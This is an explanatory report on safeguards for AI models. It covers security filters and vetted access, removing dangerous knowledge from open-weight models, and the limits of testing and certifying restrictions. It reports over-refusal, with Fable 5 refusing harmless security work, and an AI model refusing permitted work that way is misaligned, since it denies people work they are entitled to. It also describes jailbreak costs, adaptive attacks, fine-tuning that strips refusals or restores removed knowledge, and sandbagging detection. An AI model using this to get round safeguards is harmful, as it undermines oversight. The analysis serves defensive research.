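Security workers were the first to complain about these safeguards. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a research team at IBM, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher found that asking it to write secure code set off the safeguards, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic had said at launch that the filters were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

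Anthropic expected the safeguards to switch models in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to ARY News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with new Opus safeguards*, so the average customer would hardly have noticed them. But that figure includes people who use Fable 5 to write novels or check spreadsheets, and someone who works on security all day would trigger the filters far more often. It also includes both harmless and harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often the safeguards switch models by mistake.

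Anthropic measured how often Fable 5 refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The rate was 0.01% for software developers who connect to the model directly and 0.49% in the Claude app. What the test counted helps explain why these rates don't match Palmiotti's experience. It covered 16 policy areas, not only security. It also presumably didn't count a harmless request as refused if Opus 4.8 answered it instead, even though the customer had paid for Fable 5 and received something weaker.

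In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the complaints used the wrong comparison. Anthropic was never going to sell Mythos 5 to everyone, he said, so without the filters people would have had Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good answer for most customers, but it doesn't help a security worker who needs the stronger model for work that triggers the filters.

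Refusals can do damage in an emergency. In July Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that closed models had refused or flagged a lot of legitimate work when his company sought help during an attack. Analysing an attack looks much like preparing one, he explained in Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026). A company under attack can't wait for a maker to adjust its classifier, so it has good reason to keep a less restricted model ready. David's friends made the same kind of substitution when they dropped their filters to get their work done.

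The companies responded partly by letting more people bypass the filters. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) connects GPT-5.6-Cyber to the high refusal rates that defenders had encountered at several companies. Even vetted users had complained. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused more than 40% of the high-risk requests in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI said the newer model's 95% completion rate addressed researchers' feedback about persistent refusals.

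Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which began with Opus 4.7. Members face fewer blocks when they use Opus 5 to find and check security flaws. Businesses can also apply to have the blocks on penetration testing removed, so that they can test their defences by attacking their own systems. This vetting is a little like the screening of customers for the early kosher smartphones.

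Vetting creates a weak point, because someone who takes over an approved account doesn't need a jailbreak. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, makes them attest that their work is authorised and monitors what they do. Since 1 September it has also required individuals in Daybreak to log in with a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. These measures don't stop an approved user from misusing the model, though OpenAI might detect the misuse through monitoring.

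Anthropic also loosened the filters for the public. Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, and the company expects its filters to step in about 85% less often than Fable 5's. They still block exploits, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Defenders who lack it, such as those checking a program they bought, have to apply for verified access.

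According to Anthropic, the looser classifiers still catch nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's. But they now let through much of the ability to find software flaws that Anthropic had recently kept from the public. In the test on open-source software, Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4% of targets, and Mythos Preview found one in 76.7%. In the spring, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell, partly because it was so good at finding flaws.

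## Downloadable models with dangerous knowledge removed

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline and repair its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor, update or recall the copies that people run.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use two OpenAI models to show that a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not downloaded copies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. People download OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, more than three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot roll back those copies. Users have fine-tuned thousands of other open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

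The remaining limits are in the model's weights. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo these too, so a developer can only hope to increase how much fine-tuning and data that takes. Researchers have tried to do this by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, training a finished model to lose it, and training a model to resist later fine-tuning.

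### Filtering the training data

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the training procedure computes a loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave the correct token. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. Filtering keeps this objective and changes only the training text. If no document in that text explains how to make a virus more infectious, the model can't reduce its loss by storing the explanation.

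The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their strong filter dropped any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8 to 9% of all documents. A weaker version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

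The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless facts that stand in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

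O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. They fine-tuned them on the hazardous-biology documents for about 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and 305 million tokens. The tenfold advantage over later safeguards that the Singapore Consensus cites comes from this experiment. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, but the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working. Companies often fine-tune downloaded models on their own documents, so they could remove such a safeguard by accident.

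The experiment is limited because its models were much weaker than good open models of the same size, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether someone could make a weapon. The researchers also added false information about biological threats to the training data, expecting this to strengthen the effect of filtering. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because it made them familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

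Filtering works better on some things than others. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one form of it ineffective for gpt-oss, and that filtering seems to work better on whole fields of science than on narrow topics. Filtering out toxic text hasn't reliably produced models that resist being made toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost any text. Hacking may be hard to filter out for the same reason, since so much of it is ordinary programming skill. Opus 5 became much better at hacking even though Anthropic had left hacking tasks out of its training.

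### Finer filters and removable parts

Removing whole documents also removes harmless text. An article about hydroponic farming may contain one sentence about salmonella, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

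A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, those tokens were left out of the loss, so the model could read them but was not trained to predict them. The stricter version also replaced them with a blank marker. The largest model trained the stricter way predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering out whole documents reduced the equivalent computing only about 30-fold. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry governments are far larger than these.

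Another approach trains the model on the dangerous material but stores what it learns in a part that the developer can remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of the network for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part, and afterwards they set every weight in that part to zero. In a separate experiment with two languages, text that the labels had missed also tended to change the reserved part more than the rest. The method therefore tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because the whole model learns from any article a filter misses.

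In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) took this further by adding separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Switching a module off left a model much like one trained on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. One training run can therefore produce a restricted version for the public and fuller versions for vetted users, such as those in a trusted-access programme. Producing five versions this way took a fifth of the computing needed to train them separately. A developer publishing the restricted version would have to delete the switched-off modules, because a user who downloaded them could switch them back on.

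### Training a finished model to forget

Filtering has to happen before the most expensive part of training, so it can't help a developer who already has a finished model. Unlearning can. It starts from a set of examples to forget and a set to retain, and trains the model further on both. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compare three common methods, each of which minimises a different total:

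- Gradient Difference minimises the loss on the retain examples minus the loss on the forget examples, so the model gets worse at predicting the forbidden text.
- Maximizing Entropy minimises the loss on the retain examples plus a measure of how far the model's predictions on the forget examples are from treating every token as equally likely.
- RMU works on the values the model computes internally. It pushes them in a random direction for forget examples and keeps them close to the original values for retain examples.

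All three reward a change in what the model does with the forget examples, but none directly rewards erasing what the weights store. A model can often reduce the total by suppressing knowledge it still has. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers reached this conclusion from attacks on unlearned models, in which they found unlearning about as easy to undo as training a model to refuse.

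Lee and colleagues showed that a model can behave as if it lacks knowledge that its weights still hold. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the English-only model learned it, so the imitation training had left most of the Korean in place.

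A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model because it had no earlier knowledge of Korean to recover. Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already do it to make smaller models that cost less to run. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest unlearning first and then distilling, so that the new model copies the unlearned model's behaviour but not its hidden knowledge.

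Distilling into a completely new model costs a lot of computing, so they also tried damaging the old one partway:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the unlearned model unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 erases it completely. Higher values of α made the removed knowledge harder to recover but required more distillation to repair the model's other abilities. In the language and arithmetic experiments, the strongest setting matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

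The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It slowed the recovery of hazardous biology and hacking knowledge, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a broad test of general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training did. A large company could use more text, but nobody has shown how much would be enough.

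A newer paper, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), trained Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with hazardous biology knowledge, to imitate a *Deep Ignorance* model, which lacked it. Zephyr scored 31.3% on WMDP-Bio after this training and 32.0% after later fine-tuning. Ordinary unlearning gave a lower score at first, 28.1%, but fine-tuning raised it to 36.3%. The *Deep Ignorance* model scored lowest, at about 25% both before and after fine-tuning. The small rise after imitation training is surprising because the model in the Korean experiment, also trained to imitate one without the knowledge, recovered its own quickly. A different distillation method or milder fine-tuning might explain the difference.

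### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

A developer can also prepare the model for the attack. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, one standard unlearning method, NPO, leaves the weights at a point where small changes are enough to bring the knowledge back. The remedy is to train against the worst small change. In simplified form, the developer looks for the weights *w* that minimise

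(the maximum of F(*w* + *d*) over all changes *d* no larger than *r*) + λ × R(*w*)

Here F measures how much of the forbidden knowledge the model still shows, R measures its errors on everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. Each round of training finds the small change *d* to the weights that would restore the most knowledge, then adjusts the weights so that even this change restores little. The formula does not protect against changes larger than *r*, and an attacker who keeps fine-tuning can presumably move the weights further than that.

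Developers of earlier defences of this kind often reported resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. The longer-lasting defences tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that current safeguards of this type leave the harmful knowledge in the model.

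The newest result is better but still modest. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports tests that used NPO to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, with and without added training meant to make relearning harder. NPO alone lowered the model's score to 26%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning on 60 samples of the removed material raised it to 63%. With the added training, the score after the same fine-tuning was only 36%.

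That is a large improvement, but 60 samples is a very small attack. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models by fine-tuning them on two passes through more than 24,000 documents. It would be premature to treat the newer method as an alternative to filtering until someone tests it against an attack of that size.

### What it costs to restore the knowledge

The most direct way to judge these methods is to measure how much training an attacker needs to restore the missing knowledge. Filtered models are a useful baseline because they have to learn the subject more or less from scratch. In the Wikipedia experiment, they needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, and the model with the zeroed part needed 92 million. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed 13 million, about a seventh as many.

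Rathi and Radford found a similar difference. Their largest model needed 13 times as many tokens to regain medical knowledge after the stricter token filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method. After document filtering it needed only 1.5 times as many as after RMU, so coarse filtering may be hardly more durable than unlearning.

These ratios favour filtering, but the sums of money are small. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took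 12 to 20 hours on one high-end AI chip and cost $47 to $79.

| Experiment | Model and removed subject | Material used to restore it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* | 7 billion parameters, hazardous biology, unlearned | 60 samples | Score of 63%, or 36% with added training |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million, biology, unlearned | 13 million tokens | Restored |
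| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million, biology, filtered | 85–92 million tokens | Restored |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion, hazardous biology, filtered | 305 million tokens | Still resistant |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, viral proteins, filtered | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | Restored for under $80 |

Restoring the largest protein model took less than half a percent of the 315 billion tokens used in its original training. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used about 1/1,800 of their original training text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run of that attack would now cost about $50, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues' own results don't show a reversal, since their models were still resisting when the attack ended. But making the attack two or three times longer would add little to the cost, and O'Brien and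 colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more.

It isn't clear how the cost of restoring the removed knowledge grows for the largest models. In the protein experiments it rose from about $15 at 650 million parameters to $47–79 at 3 billion, roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, restoring it in a model a hundred times larger would cost less than $8,000. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a greater share of their original training to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller share. This may be because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

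Material and skill may cost an attacker more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and expect that an attacker would need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to assemble a good collection of dangerous text. They did not release the text they had filtered out. How much this hinders an attacker depends on the subject. Most viral protein sequences are in public databases, so anyone who wants to restore a protein model's missing knowledge can download what the developer left out. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need support from controls on the data or on access to the models.

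Restoring a missing ability is therefore harder than restoring a blocked one, but a hobbyist with the right documents can do either with a small model.

### Giving the model a document

A user may be able to get answers from a filtered model without changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but left the models able to understand a text on the subject, and a search tool can supply such texts automatically.

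One of the safeguards added after training, circuit breaking, did help here. It trains a model so that harmful material produces internal values unrelated to the ones it used to produce, which scrambles the model's processing of the subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when given the abstract. But fine-tuning weakens circuit breaking, and when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, every defence they tested failed. A year later, Casper and colleagues still list this as an unsolved problem.

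How much the gap matters depends on what the document contains. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if it states the answer plainly, a person could find and read it without a model. The gap is worrying when a task requires many documents and some judgement about which to trust. Human experts search the web better than novices do, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge might also search badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

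The same gap could be useful to a company that hosts its own model. The company could train one model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a vetted scientist is using it, but nobody could enforce that restriction on a downloaded copy.

### Losing useful knowledge

Vaccine makers need much of the same virology as weapon makers, so a filter that removes dangerous knowledge will usually remove useful knowledge too. For example, WMDP-Bio covers viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), which a gene therapy researcher would want a model to know about.

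Removing dangerous knowledge has mostly left general abilities intact. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in subjects unrelated to biology. Leaving out viral proteins hardly affected how well the protein models predicted other proteins. The losses are greater in subjects close to the removed material. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered scores in biology, which they had wanted to keep, but not in other sciences.

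The more cautious the filter, the more harmless material a developer loses. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of the relevant documents, but then only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant, so more than half of those removed would be harmless. Their own stricter filter discarded all Wikipedia articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment to catch stray biology. Zeroing a reserved part of the network preserved more knowledge of these neighbouring subjects for the same loss of biology knowledge, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

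A model's ignorance can also harm ordinary users. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, the models often answered anyway. One described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Another said that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A developer would want the model to decline such questions, and the stricter token filter made this easier. After training to refuse, the models built with that filter declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not refuse other requests notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

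### How long one restricted model matters

Someone who wants the biology knowledge missing from a restricted model can use another model instead of modifying the restricted one. OpenAI considered this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and let it browse the web during the biology training. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. Removing the biology knowledge from gpt-oss would therefore have kept little from anyone willing to download the other model.

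A restriction matters more when the restricted model is ahead of every unrestricted model that people can download. How long it stays ahead depends on how quickly other open models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models in early 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It had earlier estimated three months. The gap is wider for some skills, including hacking. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the hacking ability of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

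These averages may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune them to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, estimated the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, where developers can't see the questions in advance.

Suppose a company published a model in January that equalled the best closed models but lacked dangerous knowledge of biology. If other developers kept to their usual pace and didn't filter out that knowledge, people could download an equally capable model that has it by about May on Epoch AI's general measure, or by November on the most pessimistic figure for private tests. The restriction would have mattered for four to ten months. This is close to the best case, because most open models start out behind the closed ones and have rivals at about the same level. For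 gpt-oss, that period was close to zero. No one seems to have measured the lag for dangerous biology itself, which could be longer if few open developers train their models for it.

Waiting also makes the ability cheaper to use. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 in January costs about $43 in May and $12 in November. Estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. All these estimates are for running a model, so they don't measure how quickly fine-tuning is getting cheaper.

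Falling prices also make the ability available on smaller machines, where nobody can monitor its use. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. Someone might therefore be able to run a model at home that equals the restricted one by the following January.

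A delay of several months can still be useful, particularly in hacking, where defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. To maintain the delay, a developer has to filter each new model, and other developers have to do the same. If every leading open developer removed the same knowledge, people who wanted it would have to restore it themselves, and the effort of collecting the right documents would begin to hinder them. But if one developer left it in, the others would have removed some useful biology from their models without keeping the dangerous knowledge from anyone for long.

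## What testing can show about a restricted AI

A developer who removes or blocks dangerous knowledge in a model may want a certifier to confirm that the limit works. Confirming a limit is much easier on a phone, because its parts and programs make up a finite list. An examiner can in principle check everything on that list, though they may miss something, such as the small browsers inside approved apps that SafeTelecom had to disable.

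A certifier can test only a sample of what a chatbot can do, because its users can type anything. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, builds text from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and people often have it write answers of 250 tokens (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024, *Model Equality Testing*). The number of possible answers of that length is 128,256 to the power of 250, which is nearly 1,300 digits long. Most of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to check. The possible prompts are just as numerous. A chatbot also usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and grant it the next time.

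### What a clean sample proves

Suppose testers draw *n* prompts at random from those that users will send, and the chatbot handles all of them properly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/*n*.

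| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A chatbot that passes 10,000 tests without a failure may still fail 300 times in a million uses, or it may never fail, and the test results can't distinguish these cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while chatbots in use answer billions a day. Even a chatbot that passed three million tests could therefore fail a thousand times a day.

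Drug companies use the same rule to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

That question applies to chatbots too, because testers usually have another model grade the answers. In its technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI compared its automatic grader with human reviewers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the grader missed 21 of the 85 answers that people had marked as positive, which presumably means the attack had worked. If a grader misses a quarter of all failures, 10,000 apparently clean tests are consistent with up to about 400 failures in a million uses, instead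 of 300. For two other models, people found no positive answers in the sample, so FAR.AI couldn't measure how many the grader would miss.

A small failure rate also adds up when somebody keeps trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

After 5,000 attempts it is over 99%. Typing 1,000 requests by hand would take great patience, but a simple program can send them overnight.

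A safety guarantee also weakens as a conversation gets longer. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, calculate that if testers can guarantee only a 95% chance of a safe reply at each turn, the guarantee for the whole conversation falls to 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty. A real chatbot may do better than its guarantee. But to make a claim about whole conversations, a certifier should test whole conversations, because a good score on single replies supports only a much weaker claim.

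Testers can get more information from each prompt by sending it many times. Jones and colleagues did this with requests about dangerous substances and found that even prompts the model almost always refused had a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They took the ten prompts with the highest chances and fitted a line to predict how the highest chance rises as the number of prompts grows. Using 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their misuse forecasts. A certifier could use such a forecast to warn about failures too rare to appear in the test, though a factor of ten is a wide margin for a certificate.

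### Attackers who adapt

The limit of 3/*n* holds only if future prompts resemble the test prompts. An attacker picks prompts that are likely to make the chatbot fail, so a chatbot that fails once in 10,000 ordinary conversations may fail in most conversations with an expert attacker. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts resemble those in use, and that attackers don't change their approach.

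The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers learn from each refusal, so their tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. The assumption can also be wrong in the defender's favour. If all 1,000 attempts rely on one trick that the classifier recognises, the last is no more likely to succeed than the first, and the company may have closed the account by then.

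In practice, adaptation has mostly helped attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-perfect reported results on fixed tests. Adapted attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The journalists in Bnei Brak succeeded without such expertise, by asking follow-up questions for a few minutes.

An attack can also fail because the attacker searched badly. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested defences that randomly alter each prompt before a model reads it. Their attack failed more than 60% of the time in a setting where they expected the true protection to be low. They concluded that the randomness made working prompts harder to find but did not eliminate them.

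A certifier can report how hard the testers tried as well as their success rate, which isn't enough on its own. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured this effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, built from known jailbreak techniques, against four models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and estimated what an attacker using the same tools would spend to find one.

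Finding an attack that worked in every area tested (a universal jailbreak) cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked for hacking alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. It added that this result is "not a certificate of safety".

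The simplest way to price a jailbreak is to divide the total spent by the number found. According to FAR.AI's technical report, this can mislead because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and a hundred slight variations on one idea are harder to come across than a hundred unrelated jailbreaks. So FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding the first.

The prices assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert testers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, measures effort in expert time instead. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, but they could still bypass every system they tested. A certificate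 should probably give both dollars and expert time, since neither unit is perfect and dollars are a poor measure of a clever person's effort, though they work well for an automated search.

### When a model fails a task

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability being tested, or the testers may have worded the task badly, left out a useful tool or stopped the model too early. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Without enough of it, a certifier may record an ability as missing when the model has it.

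In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the model scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues then trained it to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and it beat the human experts' score. They consider it a key flaw to test only the version a company releases, so they trained the model as an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing might. The training to remove refusals cut the refusal rate to nearly 0% with little tuning, and the model kept its other abilities.

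Fine-tuning can help testers detect when a model does worse on tests than it could, but it leaves some gaps. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) points out that it doesn't measure what a model would gain from tools, from software that lets it work as an agent, or from a very large training run. Testers may also have worse training material than an attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model can't carry out serious hacking, gives the example of a state with its own secret database of software flaws. It suggests allowing for this with a cautious threshold, so that the model has to fall well short of the dangerous level.

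Testers can also let the model work longer. An AI agent works through a task by producing tokens, and most tests stop it after a fixed number. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, agents solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only after testers raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A certifier who used the smaller limit could wrongly place that model below a danger threshold.

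AISI's *More compute, more capability* later found a larger effect. It estimates the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. That length was about two hours when models could use 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours when they could use 50 million. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to be the ones that worry a certifier most.

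This extra effort isn't very expensive for a single attempt. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. The total cost grows because testers must run many tasks several times each, and because each further gain costs more than the last. On AISI's hacking tasks, every doubling of the token limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

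Plotting success against the number of tokens helps testers decide when to stop. If the line is still rising at the end of the test, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. If it has levelled off, testers can be more confident that more of the same effort won't help. On a set of health questions, every model levelled off within the usual limit. Wallace and colleagues also found that having gpt-oss answer a biology question many times and taking the most common answer didn't improve its score. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a flat line may reflect the test's design. For instance, a model that can't run its code can't use extra time to find its mistakes.

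Testing cannot prove that a restricted model lacks an ability, however hard testers try to elicit it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to match the effort a motivated attacker would make, but acknowledges that there is always some way to improve a model's performance and no clear point at which to stop. A certifier can honestly say only that the model failed to show the ability after a stated amount of fine-tuning and with a stated token limit.

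### Mathematical certificates

Researchers also use "certified" in a mathematical sense, which is different from a rabbi's stamp or an auditor's report. A mathematical certificate is a proof that a model's output will stay the same for every input in a stated set. The proof covers inputs that nobody has tried, so it doesn't depend on how hard anyone attacked the model.

For chatbots, the output in question is usually a safety classifier's verdict. Suppose the classifier flags a harmful request, and an attacker changes a few words to get it past the classifier. One way to rule this out is to make many copies of the request, hide random tokens in each, run the classifier on all the copies and average its scores. If the attacker's version differs from the original by only a few tokens, many copies will have all those tokens hidden. These are identical to copies of the original with the same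 tokens hidden, so the classifier must score them the same.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let *A* be the average score for the original request, where 1 means certainly harmful, β the chance of hiding each token, and *d* the number of tokens the attacker changes. The chance that all the changed tokens are hidden is βᵈ. In every other case the proof assumes the worst, that the classifier is completely fooled, so

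average score for the changed request ≥ *A* − (1 − βᵈ)

Suppose *A* is 0.99, and the system hides 90% of the tokens and blocks any request with an average above 0.5. If the attacker changes two tokens, the average can't fall below 0.99 − 0.19 = 0.80, so the system is certain to block the request. With six changes the lower limit is 0.52, which still guarantees a block. With seven it is 0.47, so the proof no longer guarantees a block.

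A classifier given only a tenth of a request will often fail to recognise it, so an average of 0.99 is optimistic. If the system hides only half the tokens, the classifier gets more of the request, but the limit falls to 0.49 after a single change. Better protection against small changes therefore tends to reduce accuracy.

Chen and colleagues got their best results by replacing tokens at random instead of hiding them. For a safety classifier built on GPT-4o, their proof covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens. For one built on a small Llama model, it covered 6.41, but only if the attacker could change nothing outside a padded section of the prompt.

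With Llama 3's vocabulary, about three trillion prompts differ from a given 20-token request in exactly two tokens. No tester could try them all, but the proof covers every one. They are still a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁰² possible prompts of that length. More importantly, the proof doesn't cover obvious ways to ask again, such as rephrasing the request, translating it or spreading it over several messages, because these change nearly every token.

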